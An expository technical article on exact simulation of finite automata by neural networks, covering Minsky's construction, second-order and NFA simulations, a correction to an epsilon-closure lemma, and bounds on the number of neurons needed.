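# Neural Networks and Finite Automata: What Exact Simulation Constructions Establish and What They Do Not

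## What is a finite automaton, and when does a network simulate one exactly?

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a machine with limited memory. It reads a string of symbols from left to right, and after each symbol it is in one of finitely many states. Its final state determines whether the answer is yes or no. A neural network is a system of simple numerical units with weighted connections between them. Training usually finds the weights from examples, but researchers can also set them by hand, and since the 1940s they have done so to build networks that do exactly what a given automaton does. Such a construction proves that suitable weights exist. What else it shows, especially about trained networks, depends on what "exactly" means, and the literature uses the word in several senses.

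### Strings, languages and automata

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions: an alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols from it. The empty string, which has no symbols, also counts. A formal language is any set of strings over one alphabet, with no requirement of grammar or meaning. For example, the set of all binary strings of length seven is a language. A device recognises a language if it outputs yes for every string in the set and no for every other string.

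The modern definition of a finite automaton is close to the one in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959). Rabin and Scott pictured a black box: someone types in a question symbol by symbol and presses an "end of question" button, and a light shows yes or no. Formally, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, a start state q₀, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that assigns to each state q and symbol a exactly one next state δ(q, a). Applying δ repeatedly extends it from symbols to strings: δ(q, wa) = δ(δ(q, w), a), where w is a string and a is the symbol after it. The automaton accepts w if δ(q₀, w) is an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA recognises it.

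A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several next states for the same state and symbol, or none. It accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. Rabin and Scott noted that these choices involve no probabilities, and proved that NFAs recognise the same languages as DFAs. Any NFA can be converted into a DFA whose states are sets of the NFA's states, where the current set contains every state the NFA could be in at that moment. Since n states have 2ⁿ subsets, the DFA can have up to 2ⁿ states. For example, an NFA with four states can recognise the binary strings whose third symbol from the end is 1 by guessing which 1 is the relevant one and then counting two more symbols. A DFA has to keep track of the last three symbols, which takes eight states.

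Three languages will serve as running examples. Parity is the set of binary strings with an even number of 1s. "Ends in 1" is the set of binary strings whose last symbol is 1. The third, aⁿbⁿ, contains the strings over the alphabet {a, b} that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two-state DFAs recognise the two binary languages:

| Language | Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
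|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even (start) | even | odd | yes |
| Parity | odd | odd | even | no |
| Ends in 1 | last symbol not 1 (start) | last symbol not 1 | last symbol 1 | no |
| Ends in 1 | last symbol 1 | last symbol not 1 | last symbol 1 | yes |

No DFA recognises aⁿbⁿ. To see why, one needs a way of counting the states that a language demands.

### How many states a language needs

Two strings x and y are equivalent with respect to a language if, for every string z, either xz and yz both belong to the language or neither does. If a DFA that recognises the language is in the same state after x as after y, then for every z it accepts both xz and yz or neither, so x and y are equivalent. Inequivalent strings therefore need different states. This observation led to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and Rabin and Scott published both Myhill's version and Nerode's. By this theorem, a language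 is regular if and only if it has finitely many equivalence classes, and the number of classes is the smallest number of states that any DFA for the language can have. The classes can serve as the states of a DFA, with the symbol a leading from the class of x to the class of xa. This DFA is minimal, and it is unique except for the names of its states.

Parity has two classes, and so has "ends in 1", which means that the automata in the table are already minimal. For aⁿbⁿ, consider the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. Adding bⁿ to a string of n a's gives a member of the language, while adding it to a string of any other number of a's does not. All these strings are therefore inequivalent, there are infinitely many of them, and no finite set of states suffices. (Rabin and Scott ran the same kind of argument on strings with n zeros, a 1, and n zeros again.)

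But the number of states is a crude measure, as the two binary examples show. Each string w induces a map on the states of a DFA, which sends q to δ(q, w). These maps form the automaton's transition monoid under composition. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, and here the identity is the map induced by the empty string. A DFA with r states has at most rʳ such maps, so its transition monoid is always finite. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) bases its whole treatment of recurrent networks on the transition monoid, because it describes how strings act on the states regardless of how the states are labelled.

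For parity the monoid has two elements, "leave the state alone" and "swap the states". Swapping twice restores the original state, so no input destroys information about the earlier state. The monoid for "ends in 1" has the identity and two resets, "go to the accepting state" and "go to the other one", and a reset erases the earlier state. "Ends in 1" is also a definite language, which means that membership depends only on the last r symbols for some fixed r, here r = 1. Parity is not definite for any r, because changing a single symbol changes the answer however far back it is. Two automata of the same size can therefore differ greatly in what a network must do to simulate them.

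### The networks

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A feedforward network arranges its units in layers, with connections only from earlier layers to later ones. It takes an input of fixed size and produces an output in one pass. A recurrent network has loops. It holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates this vector each time a new symbol comes in. The simplest version in common use is the Elman network, which Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, define by the update

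h(t) = σ(U h(t−1) + V x(t) + b).

Here h(t) is the hidden state after t symbols, and x(t) is a vector that represents the t-th symbol. This vector is typically a one-hot encoding, with a 1 in the entry for that symbol and 0 in all others. U and V are weight matrices, b is the bias vector, and σ applies the activation function to each entry separately. A readout then turns the final hidden state into a yes or a no.

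Three activation functions recur in the theory. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a smooth version of the threshold function that approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, x), so it leaves positive inputs unchanged and has no upper limit. Because threshold units output only 0 or 1, a recurrent network of D such units has at most 2ᴰ hidden states. Each state and input symbol determine exactly one next state, so the network is a DFA, though possibly a very large one.

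The connection with automata is as old as the mathematical neuron. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled nerve cells as threshold units that fire or stay silent at discrete moments, and showed that nets without loops compute logical combinations of what the inputs did at fixed times in the past. They also argued that a net which changes as it learns has a fictitious equivalent with unchanging connections, and added a caution: "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Their treatment of nets with loops was hard to follow. The logician Stephen Kleene called it obscure, thought he had a counterexample to one of its formulas, and worked the matter out afresh at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1951. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum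 that reached print in 1956, proved that nets without loops can detect only definite events, and that nets with loops can detect precisely the events he named regular, which are also the ones that any finite automaton can detect. Marvin Minsky gave the result its best-known form in a book of 1967, with a direct recipe for the weights. Every finite-state machine, he wrote, is "equivalent to, and can be simulated by, some neural net", a line that the online survey chapter *Minsky's neural automata* singles out as the crucial theorem of the field. (Svete and Cotterell trace the recipe back further, to work of Minsky's from 1954.)

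### Same answers or same states

The weakest requirement for a network to simulate an automaton is language equivalence, which means that both accept the same strings, regardless of their internal workings. Rabin and Scott defined the equivalence of two automata in this way. Svete and Cotterell, whose networks assign probabilities to strings, similarly distinguish weak from strong equivalence. Two models are weakly equivalent if they give every string the same probability, and strongly equivalent if the steps by which they generate a string also correspond one to one.

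State-preserving simulation asks for more. Write f(h, a) for the hidden state that the network reaches from h on reading the symbol a. The network preserves the states of a DFA if there is an encoding c, which gives each state q its own vector c(q), such that

f(c(q), a) = c(δ(q, a)) for every state q and every symbol a.

In words, taking a step in the automaton and then encoding the result gives the same network state as encoding first and then taking a step in the network. If the network also starts at c(q₀), then by induction it is at c(δ(q₀, w)) after reading any string w. If its readout outputs yes on the codes of accepting states and no on the other codes, the network and the automaton accept the same language. This helps with proofs because the step condition consists of finitely many equations. Parity has two states and two symbols, so with that start state and readout, checking four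 equations guarantees the right answer on strings of every length.

Checking is much harder without a known encoding. Rabin and Scott proved that if two automata with r and s states differ on any string, they differ on one shorter than r times s. A network of four threshold units has 16 possible hidden states, so comparing it with the two-state parity automaton would require trying all strings of up to 31 symbols, which is laborious but possible. With a hundred units the bound is 2¹⁰¹, and no test set comes close to covering all strings up to that length. Good behaviour on the strings tested therefore does not establish exactness in either sense.

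An exact simulation must also start in the right state. Kleene illustrated this with a story about robots for the "Tuvian Navy", whose nets have correct transitions but the wrong initial state. The robots are to abandon ship once they have smelled no rat for three hours and land is in sight. Their nets start with every neuron silent, which is also the condition of a net that has gone three hours without a rat, so at the installation ceremony all of them jump overboard within moments of someone connecting the batteries. Kleene's nets also differ from the equation above because they in general produce their output two time steps after the event. This delay is harmless for most purposes, but strictly speaking a net with a lag satisfies a modified equation.

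A more important loosening allows several codes for one state. In Minsky's construction, as Svete and Cotterell present it, the hidden state encodes both the automaton's current state and the symbol that led there. A state then has a different code for each symbol by which the automaton can enter it, so no single-valued c exists. There is still a decoder d, which maps hidden states back to automaton states and satisfies d(f(h, a)) = δ(d(h), a) for all the hidden states that occur. The vectors that decode to q form the region of q. Each update moves the hidden state from region to region as the automaton moves from state to state, so this is still state-preserving simulation.

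This sense of simulation is weaker than it looks. Suppose a recurrent network recognises a regular language correctly on all strings, and its answer depends only on the final hidden state. If two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network gives the same answers on all their continuations, so the strings are Nerode-equivalent. Each reachable hidden state therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the minimal DFA, and the network's updates match the DFA's transitions. This means that any such network has a decoder from its reachable hidden states to the states of the minimal DFA. Saying that the network "contains" the minimal automaton adds nothing to saying that it answers correctly, unless one also describes the regions of hidden states that correspond to each DFA state, for instance by showing that each region is a single point or a small ball, or that a simple function can separate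 them.

The two senses can differ when an automaton is not minimal. For example, a DFA that counts 1s modulo 4 and accepts when the count is 0 or 2 recognises parity with four states, twice as many as necessary. A recurrent network with two reachable hidden states can agree with this DFA on every string, but no decoder can recover the DFA's four states from the network's two.

### One network for all strings, or one for each length

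So far, a single network has had to handle strings of every length. Many theorems about feedforward networks instead show that for each length T, some network gives the right answer on strings of length T. This reverses the order of the quantifiers, so the network may be different for each length.

Parity illustrates the difference between a recurrent network that handles strings of every length and a network built for a fixed length T. The recurrent version is one network with one set of weights, and Minsky's construction needs four threshold units for it. A fixed-length version can be a feedforward network with T inputs and T hidden threshold units, each connected to all the inputs with weight 1. The k-th hidden unit outputs 1 if at least k of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so if the string contains m 1s, the first m hidden units are on and the rest are off. Adding their outputs with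 alternating signs, starting with plus, gives 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even, and one more threshold unit can turn that sum into the answer. This network is correct for every string of length T, but it does not simulate the parity automaton step by step. It never processes the beginning of the string separately from the rest, so nothing in it corresponds to the automaton's state after the first few symbols. It also has no input for symbol number T + 1, and its size grows with T.

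The statement "for each length there is some network" is true of every language. Restricted to binary strings of length T, a language is a function from T bits to yes or no, and, as Kvasnicka and Pospichal (2013) recount, feedforward networks of threshold units can represent any such function. The statement therefore holds for aⁿbⁿ, with its two letters written as bits, and even for languages that no computer program can decide. A theorem of this form is informative about automata only if it also limits the networks, for instance by bounding how fast they grow with T or by requiring a common rule that produces all of them. An unrolled network meets the second requirement because it is a feedforward network made of T copies of one update, so its depth changes with the length of the string while its weights stay the same. Some update with a fixed number of threshold units handles parity at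 every length when unrolled, but no such update handles aⁿbⁿ at every length, since it would give a DFA for that language, and none exists.

Kleene described the problem in biological terms in 1951. Because an organism lives for a finite time, its behaviour could in principle be explained with loop-free nets, which respond to a fixed stretch of the past, but the net would have to grow with the stretch. For something that happened at the age of ten to affect behaviour at sixty, he estimated, a signal would have to pass along a chain of 1.5 × 10¹² neurons, and acting on the same memory at fifty-nine or sixty-one would take further connections. In his example, Solomon Grundy burns a hand on the stove on Monday. One net makes Grundy avoid the stove on Tuesday, a partly different one does so on Wednesday, and if Grundy outlives the longest chain, each new day erases one day from the beginning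 of life. Kleene proposed instead to treat organisms and machines as though they were immortal, and to ask what a finite mechanism can do over unlimited time. He noted that whether one kind of mechanism reduces to another is a significant question over unlimited time but a trivial one for any fixed, finite time.

### The arithmetic

Whether the equation f(c(q), a) = c(δ(q, a)) holds also depends on the number system in which the network computes f. Theorems may assume exact real numbers, exact rational numbers, or the finite-precision numbers of an actual computer, where each operation rounds its result. The choice hardly matters for threshold units with small whole-number weights, because every value that occurs is a small integer, but for other networks it can decide whether the equation holds. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) showed that a recurrent network with exact rational values can compute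 anything that a Turing machine can, which goes far beyond finite automata. A network whose hidden state can take only finitely many values, however, is a finite automaton whatever its design. Nowak and colleagues attribute the apparent contradictions in the literature to differences in the number system assumed. In their main example, a type of recurrent layer used in recent language models cannot track parity when it computes in floating-point numbers but can when it computes in unsigned integers.

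## How is an automaton's transition table written into a recurrent network's weights?

A state-preserving simulation needs weights that satisfy the step condition f(c(q), a) = c(δ(q, a)). For an automaton with states q₁ to qₙ, a one-hot vector s of length n can mark the current state. For each symbol a, the transition matrix T(a) has a 1 in row i and column j if δ(qⱼ, a) = qᵢ, and 0 everywhere else. If the automaton is in state qⱼ, multiplying T(a) by s selects the j-th column of T(a), which is the one-hot code of the next state. The step condition therefore holds for any network that can multiply its state by T(a) when it reads a.

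For parity, with "even" as the first state and "odd" as the second, the matrices are

T(0) = [1 0; 0 1] and T(1) = [0 1; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. T(0) leaves the state vector alone and T(1) swaps its entries. On the string 1101 the vector starts at (1, 0) and goes to (0, 1), back to (1, 0), stays there for the 0, and ends at (0, 1). The string has three 1s, the final state is "odd", and the automaton rejects.

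One can also multiply the matrices before applying them to the state vector. The product T(1)T(0)T(1)T(1), with the first symbol's matrix on the right because it acts first, equals T(1), so the whole string has the same effect as a single swap. Every string has such a matrix, and these matrices represent the transition monoid. For "ends in 1", with the accepting state second, T(1) = [0 0; 1 1]. Its two columns are equal because reading a 1 is a reset, which sends both states to the accepting state.

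### Why adding is not enough

An Elman network cannot use these matrices directly because it has a single recurrent matrix U for all symbols. The current symbol enters only through the term V x, which the network adds to U h, and this restriction is an obstacle for parity.

Consider the unit that should be on when the next state is "odd". Let it receive weights uₑ and uₒ from the units for "even" and "odd", weights v₀ and v₁ from the two input units, and a bias b. Exactly one state unit and one input unit are on at a time, so the requirements are:

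- even, reading 1: uₑ + v₁ + b > 0
- odd, reading 0: uₒ + v₀ + b > 0
- even, reading 0: uₑ + v₀ + b ≤ 0
- odd, reading 1: uₒ + v₁ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two inequalities that require a positive value gives uₑ + uₒ + v₀ + v₁ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives uₑ + uₒ + v₀ + v₁ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result, so no weights satisfy all four. The function is the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, here "the state is odd" and "the symbol is 1".

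An Elman network with threshold, sigmoid or ReLU units cannot simulate parity with one code per state and one update per symbol, whatever the codes' length or entries. The codes for "even" and "odd" must differ in some unit; say that its value is higher for "odd". From the even state, reading a 1 must then leave this unit higher than reading a 0 would, and from the odd state it must leave it lower. But the symbol adds the same amount to the unit's input in either state, so changing a 0 to a 1 shifts that input in the same direction both times. Because the activation function never decreases, the unit's value cannot rise in one case and fall in the other.

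The automaton for "ends in 1" has as many states as the one for parity but doesn't have this difficulty. Its next state is the current symbol, so U can be zero and V can copy the input. Parity is hard because a symbol's effect depends on the current state.

### Minsky's units for state–symbol pairs

Although no single threshold unit computes an exclusive-or, a unit can easily compute an AND or an OR. The next state is odd if the state is even and the symbol is 1, or if the state is odd and the symbol is 0. Minsky's construction computes the ANDs in one update and leaves the OR to the next. It has a unit for every pair of a state and a symbol, and the unit (q, a) is on when the automaton has just entered q by reading a. In the version that Svete and Cotterell give, the weights are as follows:

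- The recurrent weight from unit (p, b) to unit (q, a) is 1 if δ(p, a) = q, and 0 otherwise. The symbol b makes no difference.
- The input weight from symbol a to unit (q, a) is 1 if some transition on a leads to q. All other input weights are 0.
- Every bias is −1.

Unit (q, a) receives a 1 from the hidden state if reading a would take the automaton from its current state to q, and another 1 from the input if a is the current input symbol. The bias of −1 makes the total positive only when both are present. A DFA has exactly one next state, so exactly one unit turns on.

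For parity this makes four units, in the order (even, 0), (even, 1), (odd, 0), (odd, 1). An even state contributes (1, 0, 0, 1) through the recurrent weights, and an odd state contributes (0, 1, 1, 0). The symbol 0 contributes (1, 0, 1, 0), and the symbol 1 contributes (0, 1, 0, 1). On 1101 the network goes through these steps:

| Symbol | From the hidden state | From the symbol | Total with bias | New hidden state | Automaton state |
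|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | | (1, 0, 0, 0) | even |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | odd |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | even |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | even |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | odd |

At the start the automaton has not read a symbol, so the pair needs a placeholder. Any symbol works because the outgoing weights don't depend on it, and the table uses 0. The readout adds up the units whose state is accepting, here (even, 0) and (even, 1), and accepts if the sum is positive.

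The recurrent weights implement the missing OR. Units (odd, 0) and (odd, 1) have the same outgoing weights, so the next update depends only on whether one of them is on. The argument about codes does not rule out this construction, because "odd" has two codes that the network never has to merge into one vector.

The totals in the table are all −1, 0 or 1, as they are for any DFA, so the threshold only turns −1 into 0. As Svete and Cotterell point out, a ReLU does the same to these values, so it can replace the threshold without any change to the weights. A sigmoid needs a separate argument. The network has one unit for each pair of state and symbol, which is not always the fewest possible.

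### A layer of AND units between states

If an update may consist of two layers, each state can keep a single one-hot code. With n states and k symbols, the first layer has nk threshold units, one for each pair of state p and symbol a. Each unit has weight 1 from both the state unit for p and the input unit for a, and bias −1, so it is on exactly when the automaton is in p and reads a. The second layer has n units, which hold the new state. The unit for q has weight 1 from every first-layer unit whose transition leads to q, and bias 0, so it computes their OR.

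In the parity network, the new "odd" unit receives connections from the AND units for "even and 1" and "odd and 0". When the network is in state (1, 0) and reads a 1, only the unit for "even and 1" turns on, and the second layer outputs (0, 1). The other three cases work the same way. The impossibility argument no longer applies because the symbol first passes through the AND units, where its effect depends on the state, instead of being simply added to the state units' input.

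If each layer takes one time step, as in Kleene's nets, the network can read only one symbol every two time steps, because the AND units must receive the new state before they can process the next symbol. Minsky's network reads one symbol per time step by connecting its AND units directly to one another.

### Weights that multiply

A second-order network changes the kind of connection instead of the number of units. It has a weight Wᵢⱼₖ for every combination of a new state unit i, an old state unit j and an input unit k, and the new state is

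sᵢ(t) = σ( Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ sⱼ(t−1) xₖ(t) ).

The weight Wᵢⱼₖ is 1 if δ(qⱼ, aₖ) = qᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Because the input is one-hot, only the terms for the current symbol aₖ remain, and they sum to the i-th entry of T(aₖ)s inside σ. The weights are therefore the stacked transition matrices, and the input selects one. Parity takes eight weights, four of which are 1. For a DFA with these exact weights, the product T(aₖ)s is already one-hot, so σ can be the identity.

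Giles, Miller and colleagues used this form of update in 1992, with a sigmoid for σ, in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. They wanted to learn automata from examples, but the weights correspond to transitions in the same way when set by hand. Multiplication also allows a much smaller network for parity. One unit with the update s(t) = s(t−1)x(t) is enough if +1 stands for both "even" and the symbol 0, and −1 stands for both "odd" and the symbol 1. On the input 1101, the unit starts at 1 and then takes the values −1, 1, 1 and −1.

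*First-Order versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks* (Goudreau, Giles and colleagues, 1994) proves that a single recurrent layer of second-order threshold units is strictly more powerful than a layer of first-order units, which only add their weighted inputs. A first-order layer with a feedforward output stage can still implement any finite-state recogniser, but in general only by state-splitting, which divides a state into equivalent copies. Minsky's units (odd, 0) and (odd, 1) are such copies. The obstacle is therefore specific to one architecture with one code per state, and it does not rule out the weaker goal of accepting the right strings.

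*Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* (Dhayalkar, 2025) describes the same operation differently. Each symbol in the string selects the transition matrix that the next layer applies, and the string itself does not enter the network as a vector. Selecting a matrix by symbol has the same effect as multiplying by a one-hot input, so the update is second-order, although the paper presents the result as a standard feedforward network.

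### Vectors that mark a set of states

A vector of n zeros and ones can also represent the set of states an NFA could be in, with a 1 for each state in the set. The matrix T(a) now has a 1 in row i and column j if the NFA can move from qⱼ to qᵢ on a, so a column may contain several 1s or none.

The i-th entry of T(a)s is then the number of states in the current set from which a leads to qᵢ. Only whether this number is zero matters, so the network applies a threshold:

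s(t) = 1[T(x(t)) s(t−1) > 0],

where 1[…] is 1 in each entry for which the condition holds and 0 in the others. Dhayalkar proves by induction on the length of the string that s(t) marks exactly the states that the NFA can reach by reading the first t symbols. The network accepts if s(t) has a 1 at some accepting state after the last symbol.

A four-state NFA can recognize the binary strings whose third symbol from the end is 1. It stays in q₀ on any symbol, may also move to q₁ on any 1, and then moves to q₂ and the accepting state q₃ on the next two symbols, whatever they are. When the network reads 1101, its state vector starts at (1, 0, 0, 0) and becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1, 1) and finally (1, 1, 0, 1). The last entry is 1, so the network correctly accepts. After three or more symbols, the entries for q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the last three symbols, most recent first, which is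 the information the equivalent eight-state DFA must encode in its state. The network carries out Rabin and Scott's subset construction during the run, without listing the subsets in advance.

The threshold had no effect in this example because no state ever had two active predecessors. It is needed in general because without it, the entries count the paths that lead to each state, and these counts can grow exponentially. If an NFA has two states and every symbol leads from either state to both, the vector after t symbols is (2ᵗ⁻¹, 2ᵗ⁻¹) without the threshold and (1, 1) with it.

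Minsky's first-order construction also extends to sets if its weights are changed. With the original weights, two active predecessors would contribute 2 to a pair unit, enough to overcome the bias of −1 even if the unit's symbol were not the current input. The fix is to raise the input weights to n and lower the biases to −n. Since at most n predecessors can be active, the total never rises above zero without the right symbol. When the symbol is present, one active predecessor is enough to activate the unit. A ReLU can then no longer replace the threshold without other changes, because it would output the number of active predecessors.

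### Moves that read no symbol

Many textbook automata also have ε-moves, which change the state without reading a symbol. These moves add no computational power but make automata easier to combine. After each symbol, a network that simulates such an NFA must extend its set of states to the ε-closure, which contains every state reachable by zero or more ε-moves. A state always belongs to its own closure, so the algorithm in lecture notes from Radford University starts with that state in the result and only adds others.

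Dhayalkar gives a matrix version. If T(ε) is the transition matrix for ε-moves, the paper's lemma asserts that repeating the update

s ← 1[T(ε)s > 0]

reaches the closure of the initial set in at most n steps. Two states are enough to refute it. Let A and B be the states, with one ε-move from A to B, and start with A alone. The closure is {A, B}, or (1, 1). The update instead takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (0, 0), where it stays. If there are no ε-moves at all, T(ε) is zero and the first application erases the whole set, which should have stayed as it was. And if there is a second ε-move, from B back to A, the vector alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for ever.

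The error in the proof is the claim that each update leaves the active states active. In fact k repetitions compute the states reachable by exactly k ε-moves, whereas the closure requires k or fewer. Adding the identity matrix I repairs this:

s ← 1[(I + T(ε))s > 0].

Now each state also contributes to itself and nothing disappears. In the example (1, 0) goes to (1, 1) and remains there. After k repetitions the vector marks all states within k ε-moves, and since a shortest path never visits a state twice, n − 1 repetitions always suffice. With this change the lemma is true, and so is the paper's theorem on the simulation of NFAs with ε-moves, which relies on it. (The matrices need one more correction. The paper defines them with starting states as rows, but its updates require starting states as columns, as in the examples here.)

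The paper's experiments do not show which rule its code used. Dhayalkar tested the closure alone on random NFAs with six or twenty states, and the network made no errors. The printed rule could hardly have achieved this, so the program presumably keeps the states already reached. But when Dhayalkar copied the weights from complete NFAs and compared acceptance decisions, agreement was 99.4% for the smaller machines and 95.4% for the larger. An exact construction with hand-set weights should make no mistakes, so the program must differ from the theorem somewhere, although Dhayalkar treats these figures as confirmation of the theorem.

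The sequel, *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2026), orients the matrices correctly but again defines the closure by an update without the identity term. For the procedure, it refers back to a 2026 paper on NFA simulation, so the omission seems to have persisted into 2026.

The sequel also raises some of the thresholds, which causes a different problem. In an alternating automaton, some states are universal, meaning they accept the rest of the string only if all their successors do. Dhayalkar gives a unit with d incoming transitions a bias of −(d − 0.5), so it activates only if all d predecessors are active. This computes an AND over predecessors, but the definition requires an AND over successors. Suppose a universal start state leads on the symbol a to q₁ and q₂, and only q₁ is accepting. By the paper's own definition, the automaton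 rejects the string a. The network activates both q₁ and q₂ and accepts because q₁ is accepting. A correct version would start from the accepting states and work backwards through the string, computing whether each state accepts what remains.

For ordinary NFAs, once the identity is added to T(ε), the network needs no closure steps. Applying the threshold to (I + T(ε))ⁿ⁻¹ gives a matrix C with a 1 in row i and column j if qᵢ is in the ε-closure of qⱼ. If we replace each T(a) with 1[C T(a) > 0] and start from the closure of q₀ instead of q₀ alone, each new matrix performs a symbol's transition and all the ε-moves that may follow it, so the network again makes one thresholded update per symbol.

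## How many neurons does an automaton need?

Minsky's network has one unit for every pair of state and symbol, so an automaton with n states and k symbols needs nk units. With 2²⁰ states, about a million, and a binary alphabet, that is about two million units. Since d threshold units have 2ᵈ joint values, twenty units are enough to give each of these states its own code. But the units must also compute the next code from the current one, and for most automata of this size, twenty units cannot do this, whatever their weights.

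### Counting networks

The proof compares the number of automata with the number of networks. A DFA with n states over a binary alphabet has 2n entries in its transition table, and each entry can be any of the n states, so there are n²ⁿ tables. Many of them differ only in the names of the states, and some contain superfluous states. Horne and Hush, in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations*, therefore count only minimal machines, of which there are at least (2n)ⁿ with n states. (Their machines output a bit at every step, which makes little difference here.) Specifying one of these machines takes at least n log₂ n bits.

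A threshold unit with d binary inputs has infinitely many possible weights, but it can compute only about 2^(d²) different functions, up to a constant factor in the exponent (Šíma, 2008, *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*). In a network of d units that all receive input from one another, each unit computes one such function, so there are about 2^(d³) different networks. For every n-state automaton to have its own network, d³ must be at least of order n log n, so d must be at least of order (n log n)^(1/3). *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (Alon, Dewdney and Ott, 1991) proves this bound and an upper bound of order n^(3/4). Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is 276 units for 2²⁰ states.

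The same calculation gives higher bounds when the weights or connections are restricted, because fewer bits then describe the whole network. If the weights are integers no larger than some fixed power of d, each takes about log d bits, and there are d² of them. If they can only be 1 or −1, each takes one bit. A unit with two inputs computes one of just 14 functions, so its description consists mostly of the choice of inputs, about 2 log₂ d bits. For a binary alphabet, again without constant factors, the results are:

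| Restriction on the units | Bits that describe d units | Units needed for most automata | Units that suffice for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | d³ | (n log n)^(1/3) | √n |
| Weights at most a fixed power of d | d² log d | √n | √n |
| Weights 1 or −1 | d² | √(n log n) | √(n log n) |
| At most two inputs per unit | d log d | n | n |

The last row matters for hardware. Alon and colleagues considered mild constraints on a network's local structure almost necessary in practice. Under such constraints, their bounds are also linear in n, so Minsky's construction is about as good as any other for a binary alphabet.

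The counting argument does not show which automata need many neurons. It also places no limit on how many updates the network makes per symbol, and the smaller constructions use more than one.

### What the hidden layers cost

Twenty state units are enough for 2²⁰ states if other units compute the transitions. If the states are numbered in binary, the next state's number is a function of 21 bits, the 20 bits of the current number and the input bit. Layers of threshold units between one state and the next can compute any such function, but these layers account for most of the network's units. Horne and Hush use this layout, in which a network simulating n states passes only ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits from one input symbol to the next.

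One way to build them splits the 21 bits into a group of 8 and a group of 13. The first layer has one unit for each of the 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns of the group of 13, and exactly one of these units is on. The second layer has 20 × 256 = 5,120 units, one for each combination of an output bit and a pattern of the group of 8. Each of these units turns on if the 8 bits match its pattern and the active first-layer unit is one for which its output bit should be 1. An OR unit for each output bit then combines the second-layer units for that bit. The total is 13,332 units, compared with two million in Minsky's construction.

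In general, the best split balances the first two layers and leads to order √(n log n) units. Horne and Hush use a similar decomposition to get the same result with weights and thresholds restricted to 1 and −1. Without this restriction, they can use a theorem by Oleg Lupanov, which reduces the size to order √n with much more complicated four-layer circuits. The difference is small, and Horne and Hush point out that the factor √(log n) is only eight even for 18 × 10¹⁸ states.

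In this layout, even unlimited weights cannot bring the size below order √n. With n state codes and two symbols, only 2n different inputs occur, and a threshold unit with at most d inputs can divide them into "on" and "off" in only about (2n)ᵈ ways, however large its weights. The whole network can therefore be specified in about d² log n bits, which gives a lower bound of order √n. Horne and Hush left open whether a longer state code would help. Šíma credits the 1996 journal version of their paper with a √n bound for any network that makes at most order log n updates per input bit. If that is right, the cube-root bound is the best available only for networks that combine very large weights with more updates than that.

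### Codes with a few active units

Indyk (1995), in *Optimal simulation of automata by neural nets*, also reached order √n, with a different construction. Cotterell and colleagues describe both this construction and the one by Dewdney that it improves on. Dewdney places the n states in a square grid with √n rows and √n columns, and has a unit for each row and each column. Two of these 2√n units are on at any time, one for the current state's row and one for its column. To set the next value of the unit for row 5, the network has to detect whether the input symbol sends the current state to row 5. The states that the symbol sends there form a pattern of cells in the grid.

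A threshold unit adds one weight for the current row and one for the current column, so it can detect only simple patterns, such as any set of cells within a single row. Other simple patterns take two units and an AND. The patterns the network must detect have √n cells on average, and about n^(1/4) simple patterns are enough to cover one of that size. Each symbol has 2√n patterns to detect, so the network needs on the order of n^(3/4) units.

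Indyk writes the number of the state with four digits in base n^(1/4), and has a unit for each value of each digit. There are now only 4n^(1/4) patterns per symbol, though each is larger, with about n^(3/4) cells. The network first combines the digits in pairs to recover the row and the column. It then covers each pattern with sets that have at most one cell in any column. Such a set is easy to detect. Give row i the weight i, and give a column the weight −i if its cell lies in row i, or 0 if it has no cell. The two weights add up to zero exactly on the set, which two threshold units and an AND can test. (Cotterell and colleagues also require that the row never decrease from one column to the next, but the test works without this.)

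The number of sets depends on how evenly a pattern's cells are spread over the columns, and a bad numbering of the states could crowd the cells into a few columns. Indyk proved that there is always a numbering for which about n^(1/4) sets cover each pattern. There are n^(1/4) patterns, so the total is about √n. For 2²⁰ states that is 1,024 before constant factors, compared with 32,768 for Dewdney's method. In exchange, the network needs four updates for every input bit.

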